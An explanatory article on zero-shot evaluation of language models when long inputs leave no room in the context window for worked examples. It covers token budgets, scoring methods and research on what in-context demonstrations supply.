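# Zero-shot evaluation of language models when the context window is too short for examples

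## What are zero-shot tests, few-shot tests and context windows?

Zero-shot evaluation tests a language model, a program that predicts text, on a task without showing it any solved examples of that task. In few-shot evaluation, the evaluator puts a few solved examples before the test question. Neither method changes the model, and the evaluator can use either when the questions are short. But a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and some test questions come with documents so long that no solved example fits beside them. The evaluator then has to test zero-shot, sometimes in a format the model has not seen in training or in the test, and the score may be well below what the model can do.

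### Models, tokens and windows

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 model, describes its tokenization scheme as a middle ground between characters and words. A frequent word gets its own token, while a rare one is split into several. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, and repeatedly choosing a next token produces new text. Evaluators use both operations to score tests.

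A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever it reads, so it may follow a bare question with an answer or with five more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers therefore usually train it further on written requests paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. This further training can greatly affect zero-shot scores. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested a base model zero-shot on 11 datasets, using questions that volunteers had phrased for human readers. It averaged 42.4%, while guessing would have scored 41.7%. After further training on a mixture of other tasks phrased the same way, the model averaged 51.4%. Some of that gain probably comes from a better grasp of written requests rather than new knowledge,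 though the experiment does not separate the two.

The prompt is the text that an evaluator gives the model, and the prompt format is the layout and wording of the question and the required answer. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can handle at once. It usually has to hold the answer as well as the prompt. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Instructions, attached documents and any reasoning that the model writes out before its answer all count towards the total. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service returns an error. Windows have grown from 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 to a million in Anthropic's newest Claude models, but the material for a single question can still take up most of the window.

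### One question, three prompts

Suppose that a chemistry test has an answer key made up of formulas, and that the right answer to one of its questions is CO2. A zero-shot prompt might look like this:

```
Answer the chemistry question.
Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? ->
```

From these two lines a model can work out that it should answer a question about chemistry. It cannot work out what the answer should look like. "Carbon dioxide" would be a sensible reply, and so would a full sentence about photosynthesis, but a program that checks replies against the key would mark both wrong. A one-shot prompt adds a single solved example, or demonstration:

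```
Answer the chemistry question.
Which metal is liquid at room temperature? -> Hg
Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? ->
```

Now the model has evidence that the answer is short, that it follows the arrow directly, and that it is a symbol and not a name. Some doubt remains, since a single example fits the rule "give the symbol of one element" just as well. With more demonstrations the prompt becomes few-shot, or K-shot where the number matters (here K is 3):

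```
Answer the chemistry question.
Which metal is liquid at room temperature? -> Hg
Which compound is table salt? -> NaCl
Which gas makes up most of the air? -> N2
Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? ->
```

The three demonstrations now show both elements and compounds as formulas, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. They help the model with task recognition, which is working out from the prompt which task the evaluator has in mind, and with format compliance, which is giving the answer in a form that the scoring procedure accepts. They contain no facts about plants. A model that knows what plants take from the air can still fail the zero-shot version because it misreads the task or answers in the wrong form.

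Radford and colleagues express the underlying point in terms of probability. A system built for one task has to estimate only p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system may face the same input under different tasks (translate this sentence, summarise it, judge its tone), so it has to estimate p(output | input, task). A language model has no separate channel for the task, so information about the task must come from the prompt or from training. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give this as the reason for including solved examples when testing base models, which can find it hard to infer the intended task from a short prompt alone.

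The LAMBADA dataset tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have been its final word. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence had to end there. As a rough substitute for that information, they added a filter that blocked common function words, and accuracy rose from 52.66% to 63.24% with the model itself unchanged. A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) addressed the same problem with examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. Each example passage ended with a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word, so that the model could infer that the answer was exactly one word.

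Brown and colleagues called this use of the prompt in-context learning. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) don't change, and the team deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training.

### Two ways of scoring

For a question with a fixed set of candidate answers, an evaluator need not let the model write anything. It is enough to compute how probable each candidate is as a continuation of the prompt, and to count the most probable one as the model's choice. If x is the prompt and a candidate answer a consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, … aₘ, its score is the sum

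log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, … aₘ₋₁).

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower total scores than short ones. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the sum by the answer's length in tokens or characters. They can also subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

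The candidates can be whole answer texts or just letters. Suppose the options for the plant question are O2, CO2, N2 and H2. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four formulas. In the lettered layout, the prompt also lists the formulas with the labels A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. A hybrid layout lists the options but scores their texts. Qian and colleagues point out that the lettered layout also requires the model to process all the options and then map its choice to a label.

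That demand can greatly affect a model's score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, ran the base model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in both layouts. It got 72.4% right when scored by answer texts but 26.5% on the same questions when scored by letters, about what guessing among four options would yield. From reading the model's output on tests of this kind, the team concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format. Mistral-7B, however, did better with letters. On the more difficult ARC-Challenge questions, again with no demonstrations, it scored 72.4% by letters and 50.1% by answer texts.

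The other way of scoring is to have the model generate text and then extract its answer. The model generates one token at a time, either taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or drawing one at random according to the tokens' probabilities. A program then searches the text for the answer, typically by matching a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a word or number, and compares it with the key. Under the strict rule of exact match, only an identical string counts as correct. According to Biderman and colleagues, evaluators commonly put demonstrations in the prompt to show the model the desired form, so that the program can find the answer. They still regard the method as highly imperfect, because models phrase their answers differently and a pattern written for one model can miss another's correct answers. Unless the evaluator publishes the extraction code or the outputs,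 outsiders can hardly tell whether an answer marked wrong was incorrect or just phrased in a way the program didn't recognize.

Evaluators choose between the two methods largely by custom. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes probability scoring as the more common choice for models trained only to predict text, and exact match on generated answers as the standard for models that have had further training. Access also matters, because many commercial services do not reveal their models' probabilities, which leaves outside evaluators with only generated text. In a zero-shot test, comparing probabilities always yields one of the candidate answers, so a model cannot lose marks by rambling or by answering in a sentence. This protects the score only partly, as GPT-NeoX-20B's result with letters shows.

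### Where the three test conditions come from

The practice of testing general language models in this way goes back largely to GPT-2. Radford and colleagues described their tests as zero-shot, meaning that they did not train the model on the tasks or alter it in any way. For reading comprehension, they gave GPT-2 a document, the conversation about it so far and the cue "A:", with no demonstration. For summaries, they appended "TL;DR:" to a news article. Without that hint, the model's average score on the measure of summary quality fell by 6.4 points. Two of the tests would not count as zero-shot today, because their prompts included examples. The translation prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences, and the prompt for factual questions contained sample questions with answers, to help the model infer the dataset's short style of answer.

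Brown and colleagues noted this ambiguity and resolved it by counting demonstrations, testing GPT-3 under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model received an instruction in ordinary language and no demonstrations. In the one-shot condition it received one demonstration, and in the few-shot condition it received as many as would fit into its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. For most tasks, they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. More demonstrations were usually but not always better, so where a dataset had separate development questions, they used those to try several numbers of demonstrations and chose the best one for the test. They reported results for all three conditions, and few-shot scores were often the highest.

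Brown and colleagues also doubted whether the zero-shot condition was always reasonable. They wrote that it is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even people may not understand a task's format without seeing an example. For instance, they noted that someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash cannot be sure which columns it should have or what belongs in it, and careful clarification may not remove the doubt entirely. A wrong table would not show that the person knew little about athletics. But people do carry out many tasks, such as translation, from an instruction alone, and Brown and colleagues thought one-shot and sometimes even zero-shot tests were the fairest basis for comparing models with humans. The zero-shot condition is thus less fair when the instruction leaves more of the task unspecified.

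GPT-3's evaluators chose to test it zero-shot, and they could compare the result with the same model's one-shot and few-shot results on the same questions. When even one example would overflow the context window, evaluators have to test zero-shot and cannot make that comparison. A low score may then reflect either a real inability or an unfamiliar format that the model would have picked up from one or two examples. Wang and colleagues caution that it can be difficult to tell a problem with the prompt from a problem with the model.

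## When do worked examples not fit in the prompt?

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many demonstrations a prompt has room for. Let L be the size of the context window in tokens, I the length of the instruction, x the length of the test input (the question and any document that belongs to it), a the room for the answer, and d the average length of a demonstration, including its own answer. Then K demonstrations fit if

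I + K·d + x + a ≤ L.

Solving for K, and rounding down because demonstrations come whole, gives the largest number that fits:

K = floor((L − I − x − a) / d).

If the result is negative, even the test question is too long for the window.

### Two worked cases

GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens. If a test with short questions uses 28 tokens for the instruction, 50 for the question and 10 for the answer, then 2,048 − 28 − 50 − 10 = 1,960 tokens remain for demonstrations. At 60 tokens each, 32 fit, which is in line with the numbers Brown and colleagues used.

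Suppose the test question is about a 6,000-token document and the context window holds 8,192 tokens. If the instruction takes 100 tokens, the question 50 and the answer 200, the test input (document and question) is 6,050 tokens long, and 8,192 − 100 − 6,050 − 200 = 1,842 tokens remain. A demonstration also needs a document, a question and an answer, about 6,250 tokens in total, so none fits (K = 0). The window would need about 12,600 tokens to hold even one.

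More generally, if each demonstration is about as long as the test input and its answer together, one demonstration fits only when x + a is at most half of L − I, and five fit only when it is at most a sixth. In the 8,192-token window above, x + a can therefore be at most 4,046 tokens with one demonstration and 1,348 with five. A bigger window doesn't help if the test inputs grow at the same rate.

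Test inputs also vary in length, and an evaluator who wants to use the same number of demonstrations throughout has to leave room for the longest. Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues (2024) did this in *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations*, where they had GPT-3.5 translate New Zealand's building rules into a formal language for automatic checking. To see how many demonstrations would fit, they appended the longest clause in their validation set, with its translation, and counted the tokens. The 4,096-token window that the model had at the time held about 30 demonstrations.

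Evaluators have to guess how much room to leave for the answer, because they set the limit before seeing any answers. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reserved 512 tokens for models with windows under 4,096 tokens, 1,024 for windows under 32,000 and 2,048 for larger ones. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, got 8,192. The model with the smallest window, about 2,000 tokens, had only about 1,500 left for the instruction and the document.

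### What uses up the window

The most obvious case is a task with long documents. Dalerci and colleagues had models summarise legal texts and ministry publications, and some of these were too long for some of the models even with no worked examples in the prompt.

In other cases, the model's own window is too short. Of the 39 models in the same benchmark, nine had windows of about 8,000 tokens or fewer. Most of the nine were small, but Llama 3.2 1B, with about a billion parameters, had a window of 128,000 tokens, while a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Microsoft's Phi-3 had 4,000. The window depends on the length of text on which the developer trained the model, and developers usually train with a short window first and lengthen it later. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) is the technical report on a base model that the Russian company Yandex released in November 2026. Yandex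 first trained the model on 17.5 trillion tokens, about 97% of the total, with a window of 8,192. It trained on the rest with windows of 32,768, 262,144 and finally 131,072. Anyone who tests such a model before the later stages has only the short window.

Images also take up space in the prompt, because a model that accepts them converts each one into tokens. If a scanned page takes up 1,500 tokens, five demonstrations with two pages each use 15,000, not counting any text.

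The transcripts of AI agents can be longer still. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as running programs and reading their output, and a complete demonstration would have to include them all. Yandex chose the 131,072-token window for the last stage of training because it holds most of the useful examples of reasoning and agents' work, which implies that some are longer. Before its agent tests, the company fine-tuned every base model in the comparison on the same agent data, so the models did not have to learn the procedure from the prompt.

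Written reasoning reduces K because it lengthens both the demonstrations and the answer. Fuchs and colleagues could fit fewer examples when they added step-by-step explanations, and they also tried a shorter version that only matched phrases in the clause to terms in the formal language. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) had trouble fitting the answer. They tested Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on questions about sets of documents between 72,000 and 115,000 tokens long, using a standard technique to extend its window from about 32,000 tokens to about 131,000. The version they had trained scored 3%. It gave no answer in 120 of 200 responses, often because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. A model half its size with a 262,000-token window scored 39.5% after the same kind of training. The smaller model was also somewhat better on shorter texts, but not by nearly enough to explain the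 gap. Qwen3-8B had so little room left for the answer that adding a demonstration was not feasible.

Finally, the same text can take more tokens in one language than in another. Tokenizers split rare words into several tokens, and if a tokenizer was built mainly from English text, nearly every Luganda word is rare. A study that had very few tokens to spare shows this effect.

### Five languages and 1,024 tokens

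*Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) compares five methods of adapting mainly English models to languages with little training text. The languages are Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai, and the base models are Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2. Two of the methods leave the model's weights unchanged, either by prompting directly in the target language or by machine-translating the prompt into English and the output back. The other three train the model further. The paper evaluates all five methods few-shot, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt.

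The prompt and completion shared a limit of 1,024 tokens, with 768 for the prompt and 256 for the completion. The researchers had trained on blocks of 1,024 tokens to save computation, and they applied the same limit to the untrained models, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096 tokens. The shortage was therefore due partly to the researchers' limited computing resources and not just to the models themselves.

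For each dataset, they found the longest test item and subtracted its length from 768 tokens. A 100-token item, for example, left 668 tokens for demonstrations. They then drew demonstrations at random and checked whether these fitted, aiming to include as many as possible and stopping after 20 attempts. Every demonstration included its own copy of the task description in the target language, which made each one longer.

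This procedure yielded a single demonstration for every task except natural language inference, in which the model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Toukmaji and Flanigan considered three demonstrations the minimum for this task, one for each possible label, and used three in random order. A task can thus have a lower limit on K as well as an upper one.

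If not even one demonstration fitted in the prompt after 20 attempts, the authors skipped the experiment instead of running it zero-shot. Another run, to build a new tokenizer for Thai, failed because it needed more than two terabytes of memory. They attribute all the other missing results to the prompt limit.

On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, direct prompts in Luganda did not fit for any of the three models, but the same test ran on all three after translation into English. The study's breakdown of model outputs also includes six Burmese and Thai datasets under translated prompts but not under direct prompts. Toukmaji and Flanigan don't discuss the reason, but translation changes the language and leaves the content much the same, so the extra tokens probably come from the language. If so, the limit removed results mainly where the text took the most tokens, and averages over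 the remaining tasks are a selective measure of direct prompting. Little information was lost on AfriMMLU, because where the test did run, with direct or translated prompts, the models scored between 10% and 26%, and guessing among four options would yield 25%.

### Fewer examples, none, or a shorter text

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, preferred to reduce the number of demonstrations rather than drop a task, which is the most drastic response. Their benchmark, HELM, first released in 2022, covered 30 models, most of which had windows of about 2,048 tokens. Google's T5 and UL2 had only 512, and the largest window, in a model from Anthropic, was 8,192. They used five demonstrations by default and, where the examples were long, lowered that number to fit each model's window. If the test input itself was too long, they truncated it.

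HELM allowed 128 tokens for a summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article. Suppose the instruction takes 20 tokens, the test article 800, and each example article with its summary 900. A model with a context window of 8,192 tokens would have room for all five demonstrations, and a model with 2,048 tokens would have room for one. A model with 512 tokens would have room for only part of the test article and no demonstrations. The three models would therefore receive different prompts for what is nominally the same test.

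HELM's published totals suggest that the shortest windows made a large difference. T5 processed 199 million tokens in 406,072 queries, or about 490 tokens per query, close to its maximum of 512. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University with a 2,048-token window, processed about 925 tokens per query over the same number of queries. The comparison is rough because the two models split text differently, but T5's average is so close to its maximum that most of its prompts must have filled the window. T5 and UL2 both ranked in the lowest third for accuracy. Liang and colleagues point out that T5's developers did not design it to learn from examples in the prompt, so short prompts can be only part of the explanation.

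Reducing the number of demonstrations also changes which ones remain. For classification tasks, Liang and colleagues picked an example of the most frequent class first, then one of the next most frequent, and so on. A prompt with room for only two examples would therefore include none from the rarer classes.

If the test input is cut, a model may know exactly what to do but lack the passage that contains the answer. This differs from the problem of missing demonstrations, where the model may not know what form the answer should take. ZeroSCROLLS, a set of long-document tests, trims documents, as do Dalerci and colleagues, who kept the instructions whole and removed text from the end of the document until the prompt fitted. They acknowledge that their policy penalises models with short windows, but they decided against processing documents in pieces because they wanted to measure the models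 and not a procedure built around them.

Researchers can also shorten the examples instead of removing some. *InstructExcel* (2023), a benchmark for spreadsheet instructions, aimed to include ten examples in every prompt, each with its own spreadsheet data. When a prompt was too long, the researchers deleted the second half of the data in each example and in the test question, and repeated this until everything fitted. Even in the two settings with the least space, all ten examples fitted, with an average of 19 lines of data in one setting and 15 in the other. The remaining data typically included the column headings and a few rows. The shortened examples still show what a good response looks like, but the test question loses data too.

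Yandex kept its demonstrations whole in its LongMemEval test by using one long dialogue for four questions. LongMemEval requires a model to find, combine and update information from a long dialogue, so a prompt with a separate dialogue for each example would soon exceed the 128K tokens that Yandex allowed. If a dialogue takes 100,000 tokens and each question with its answer takes 100, four separate items need 400,400 tokens, but four questions about one dialogue need 100,400. In the formula, d no longer includes the dialogue, which is counted once for the whole prompt instead of once per demonstration. Yandex does not specify how many of the four questions come with answers. The method requires several questions about the same text, and it shows the model how to answer questions about this dialogue rather than about dialogues in general.

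Evaluators sometimes leave out demonstrations for reasons other than lack of space. Yandex tested base models zero-shot on difficult mathematics and programming problems because demonstrations can constrain the length of a model's reasoning. Since base models often make formatting errors, Yandex gave them several attempts at most problems, up to 32 on some tests, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

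The change from one-shot to zero-shot testing affected the models' scores very differently. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Yandex's own model solved 50.5% of the problems with one demonstration and 60.4% on a single zero-shot attempt. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super base model scored almost the same with a demonstration (50.4%) but fell to 34.7% without one, about 26 points below Yandex's model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 38.1% with a demonstration but stayed close to zero on the zero-shot reasoning tests in every setting Yandex tried, so the company left it out of that comparison. The one-shot and zero-shot runs also differed in how the models chose their tokens, so the missing demonstration may not account for the whole change.

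### Window sizes in late 2026

The largest windows now hold a million tokens or more. In 2024, Google's researchers tested Gemini 1.5 on retrieval tasks with up to 10 million tokens. In the spring of 2026, Dalerci and colleagues selected 39 models, most of them open. Twenty-two of these had windows of 128,000 tokens or more, and the largest had 256,000.

The table applies the formula to the two cases worked out above and to a third, a question about documents totaling 100,000 tokens. The third case reserves 8,192 tokens for a reasoning model's answer, and its demonstrations contain only short answers without reasoning.

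| Window (tokens) | Short question | 6,000-token document | 100,000 tokens of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32 | input too long | input too long |
| 8,192 | 135 | 0 | input too long |
| 32,768 | 544 | 4 | input too long |
| 131,072 | 2,183 | 19 | 0 |
| 262,144 | 4,367 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,665 | 158 | 8 |

The context window stopped being a serious obstacle for short questions years ago, and a 6,000-token document is no longer a problem for most current models. The limit still matters for small models meant for laptops and office computers, models early in training, and researchers who keep windows short to save computation. It also matters where test inputs have grown along with the windows. Yandex, for example, extended FinQA, a test with questions about financial reports, to 128K tokens by combining many documents in each prompt. If a test item is designed to fill the window,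 a worked example of the same length won't fit.

A model may also be unable to use its full nominal window well. Yandex trained its model for a time with a window of 262,144 tokens but tested it only up to 128K, and cautions that its scores do not show how well the model works at the longer length. Long prompts are also expensive. The entire HELM evaluation used 12.2 billion tokens for more than 17 million queries, about as many tokens as 12,000 prompts of a million tokens each. An evaluator may therefore test zero-shot even when examples would fit.

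## What does a zero-shot score measure when the format is new to the model?

To score a point in an unfamiliar format, a model has to work out the task, solve it, and put the answer in a form the scorer accepts. A zero-shot score measures how often the model does all three, but it does not show which step caused a failure.

### Three conditions for a correct answer

Take the chemistry question whose right answer was CO2. The model had to recognise that the question called for a formula, know which gas plants take from the air, and write the formula where the checking program would find it. Let R mean that the model recognises the task, S that it has the skill or knowledge for this question, and C that its answer complies with the required form. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the probability of a correct answer is

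P(correct) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(C | R, S).

That equation always holds. A simpler version treats the three conditions as independent, so that each becomes a fixed number:

score = recognition × skill × compliance.

Suppose a model can solve 80% of the questions in a test. Without demonstrations, it recognises the task 90% of the time and answers in an acceptable form 70% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. A few demonstrations raise recognition and compliance to 98% each, and the score rises to 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.77, although the model's ability to solve the questions has not changed. An evaluator who sees only the 50% score cannot distinguish this model from one that solves just 52% of the questions but has 98% recognition and compliance without demonstrations.

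These numbers are invented, and the independence is assumed for illustration. In practice, a model that misreads the task will often get the form wrong too. If there are four options and a quarter of the failures come out right by chance, the two scores become 63% and 83%, and the gap shrinks to 20 points.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this breakdown. The study ran four instruction-tuned models on nine classification tasks, with and without five demonstrations, and sorted every answer into one of three groups. The first group held answers outside the permitted labels, such as "neutral" where only "positive" and "negative" were allowed. The second held answers with an acceptable meaning but a wording that the checking program missed, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment". The third held recognisable labels, right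 or wrong. Based on how each answer changed when demonstrations were added, the study attributed the gain to the label set, the format or better discrimination between the labels.

Suppose we add demonstrations to a 100-question test. Eight answers that were outside the label set become correct, and one correct answer moves outside it, for a net gain of 7 points from the label set. Another six answers become correct because the program can now read them, so format adds 6 points. Among answers that were readable all along, nine change from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong, so discrimination adds 1 point. The score rises by 14 points, almost none of which reflects better judgement.

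The real results were similar. Label set and format contributed positively for every model on every task. Discrimination was unstable, and on each dataset it was negative for at least one model. The clearest exception was ChatGPT on tasks that compare two sentences, where discrimination contributed about as much as the other two. An instruction that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as the demonstrations. The method somewhat overstates the label set's contribution, because on a task with two labels, guessing alone would make half of the answers that move into the set correct.

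### The LAMBADA experiment

GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, show that a format can both help and hurt. GPT-2's errors had already shown that a plain passage gives no sign that it ends after one more word. If the passage breaks off at "Lena picked up her" and the missing word is "violin", the model may well predict "old", as in "her old violin", which is good English but the wrong answer.

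In the zero-shot condition, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the plain passage. For the other two conditions they used the fill-in-the-blank layout with an arrow, along these lines:

```
Mia had lent Omar her umbrella. When the rain began, she rang ____. -> Omar
The hall fell silent. Lena lifted the bow and tuned her ____. ->
```

The results were as follows.

| Condition | Layout | Accuracy | Perplexity |
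|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | plain passage | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| One-shot | blank and arrow | 72.5% | 3.35 |
| Few-shot | blank and arrow | 86.4% | 1.92 |

Perplexity is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability. Its reciprocal is the probability that the model typically gave that word, which was about 33% zero-shot, 30% with one example and 52% with several.

With several examples, the full-size GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher than it did zero-shot. The smallest model in the family, with 125 million parameters, scored almost 20 points lower. Models of every size did worse with one example in the new format than with none, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

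The 10-point gain is not purely an effect of demonstrations, because the layout changed along with the number of examples. The experiment did not test the blank and arrow without examples, or plain passages with examples. Only the 13.9-point gain from one-shot to few-shot was measured with the layout held constant. The small model's weights were identical in every condition, so its score did not fall because it had lost knowledge of words or stories. It fell because the format changed from ordinary prose, which the model could handle, to one that it could not pick up even from examples.

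Demonstrations raised GPT-3's scores on two sets of factual questions, from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, may have been unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. If so, the zero-shot score of 14.4% mostly measured that unfamiliarity, since the same weights produced nearly three times as many correct answers with demonstrations.

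### What demonstrations supply

A zero-shot score underestimates a model's ability if the missing demonstrations would only have shown it which of its existing skills to use. If they would have taught it a new skill, the score fairly measures what the model could already do.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out a theory of the second kind. Every document in their account has a hidden concept that holds it together. An encyclopedia biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and it treats a prompt in the same way:

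p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

In words, the model averages the predictions it would make under each concept, giving more weight to the concepts that fit the prompt.

The bare prompt "Marie Curie was" could continue with "Polish" or with "a physicist". Suppose a model gives the nationality reading a 30% chance and the occupation reading 70%, and that an example such as "Albert Einstein was German" is ten times as likely under the nationality reading. One example changes the odds from 3:7 to 30:7, or 81% for nationality. A second such example raises them to 300:7, or 98%. The examples make the model far more likely to answer "Polish" even though they contain no information about Curie.

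Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, predictions become as good as possible with enough examples. The main condition is that the evidence each example gives about the concept outweighs the noise from joining unrelated examples, which rarely appear together in natural text. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence. They also trained small models on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but examples did not help when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The proof covers only a type of artificial text that is simpler than real text.

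In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They used six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, 26 datasets, and usually 16 demonstrations. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points and stayed well above the level without demonstrations.

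The team then changed other parts of the demonstrations to see which ones mattered. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. Showing texts without labels, or labels without texts, was about as bad as showing nothing, or worse. The models were apparently using the demonstrations to learn what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out together. Min and colleagues concluded that a model's zero-shot accuracy does not always reveal its zero-shot capacity. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) had already described examples as a way of locating a task that the model has previously learned.

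The result has limits, some of which the team pointed out. It is an average over established classification and multiple-choice tasks, but random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on one set of financial news phrases. The result also holds less well for larger models and longer prompts.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning, which means picking up a new rule from the examples. They gave models from three families three kinds of demonstrations. With correct labels, a model can use both abilities. With random labels, it can only recognise the task. When arbitrary symbols replace the labels and the prompt doesn't describe the task, the model has to learn which symbol goes with which kind of text.

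With random labels, performance hardly depended on model size or the number of examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did badly no matter how many examples they saw, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct labels. Pan and colleagues caution that even this could be an advanced form of recognition, if the model maps the new pattern onto something familiar.

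*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed it, and its accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn arbitrary labels, but it strengthened their prior associations even more, making them less likely to follow reversed labels.

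A model can switch between the two abilities as its prompt grows. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) gave GPT-4 examples of a "biased" addition, whose answers departed from the ordinary rule, and measured how often GPT-4's answers were wrong under each rule.

| Examples in the prompt | Wrong by ordinary addition | Wrong by the biased rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
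| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

Two examples with wrong sums more than halved GPT-4's errors at ordinary addition. These examples are unlikely to have taught it to add, so they must have helped it recognize that the task was addition. With 16 examples, it had learned the biased rule and mostly followed it. Lin and Lee also extended the random-label experiment beyond 32 examples, using models with longer context windows, and found that errors eventually rose. Random labels are therefore harmless only while the model is still identifying the task.

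Examples can also lead a model to perform the wrong task. Lin and Lee asked GPT-3.5 to translate from English to Korean by showing it the question "What is the color of apple?" with its translation, followed by the same question about a banana. It replied, in Korean, that bananas are yellow. They see GPT-3's one-shot dip on LAMBADA the same way: one example prompts the wrong skill, and further examples correct the mistake. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to a distracting prompt structure. Neither explanation covers the difference in layout between the one-shot and zero-shot prompts, which could explain the dip without any general law about first examples.

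*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for the two abilities in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Recognition heads moved the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and largely separate learning heads moved it towards the correct label within that set. The paper traced weak zero-shot performance to an internal state poorly aligned with the label set. Adding the recognition heads' output to a zero-shot run restored the alignment, which is good evidence that recognition was the missing ability on the classification tasks it studied. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during training, and that models in which they compete more strongly make poorer use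 of demonstrations.

Demonstrations may play an even narrower role in recent models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compares prompts that contain worked reasoning examples with prompts that only ask for step-by-step reasoning. The examples did not improve reasoning in strong models and mainly helped put the output in the expected format. Weaker models may still benefit from the reasoning in the examples.

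Leaving out the demonstrations for a familiar task, such as judging reviews, mainly makes the model worse at recognizing the task and following the format, so the score understates its skill. But if a task has an arbitrary rule that only the examples convey, a zero-shot test measures how well the model guesses the rule, which has little to do with whether it could have learned it.

### When the scorer compares probabilities

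A new format can lower the score even when the evaluator compares the probabilities of fixed answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one way this happens. Strings that express the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", must share a limited amount of probability, and the scorer counts only the string on its list.

Suppose a question has the options "computer" and "notebook", and "computer" is correct. With no hint about the wording, a model gives 30% to "PC", 20% to "computer" and 25% to "notebook". Half of its probability is on "PC" and "computer", which both express the right answer, but it is marked wrong because "notebook" scores higher than "computer". A demonstration that showed the expected vocabulary might have moved enough probability from "PC" to "computer" to change the result.

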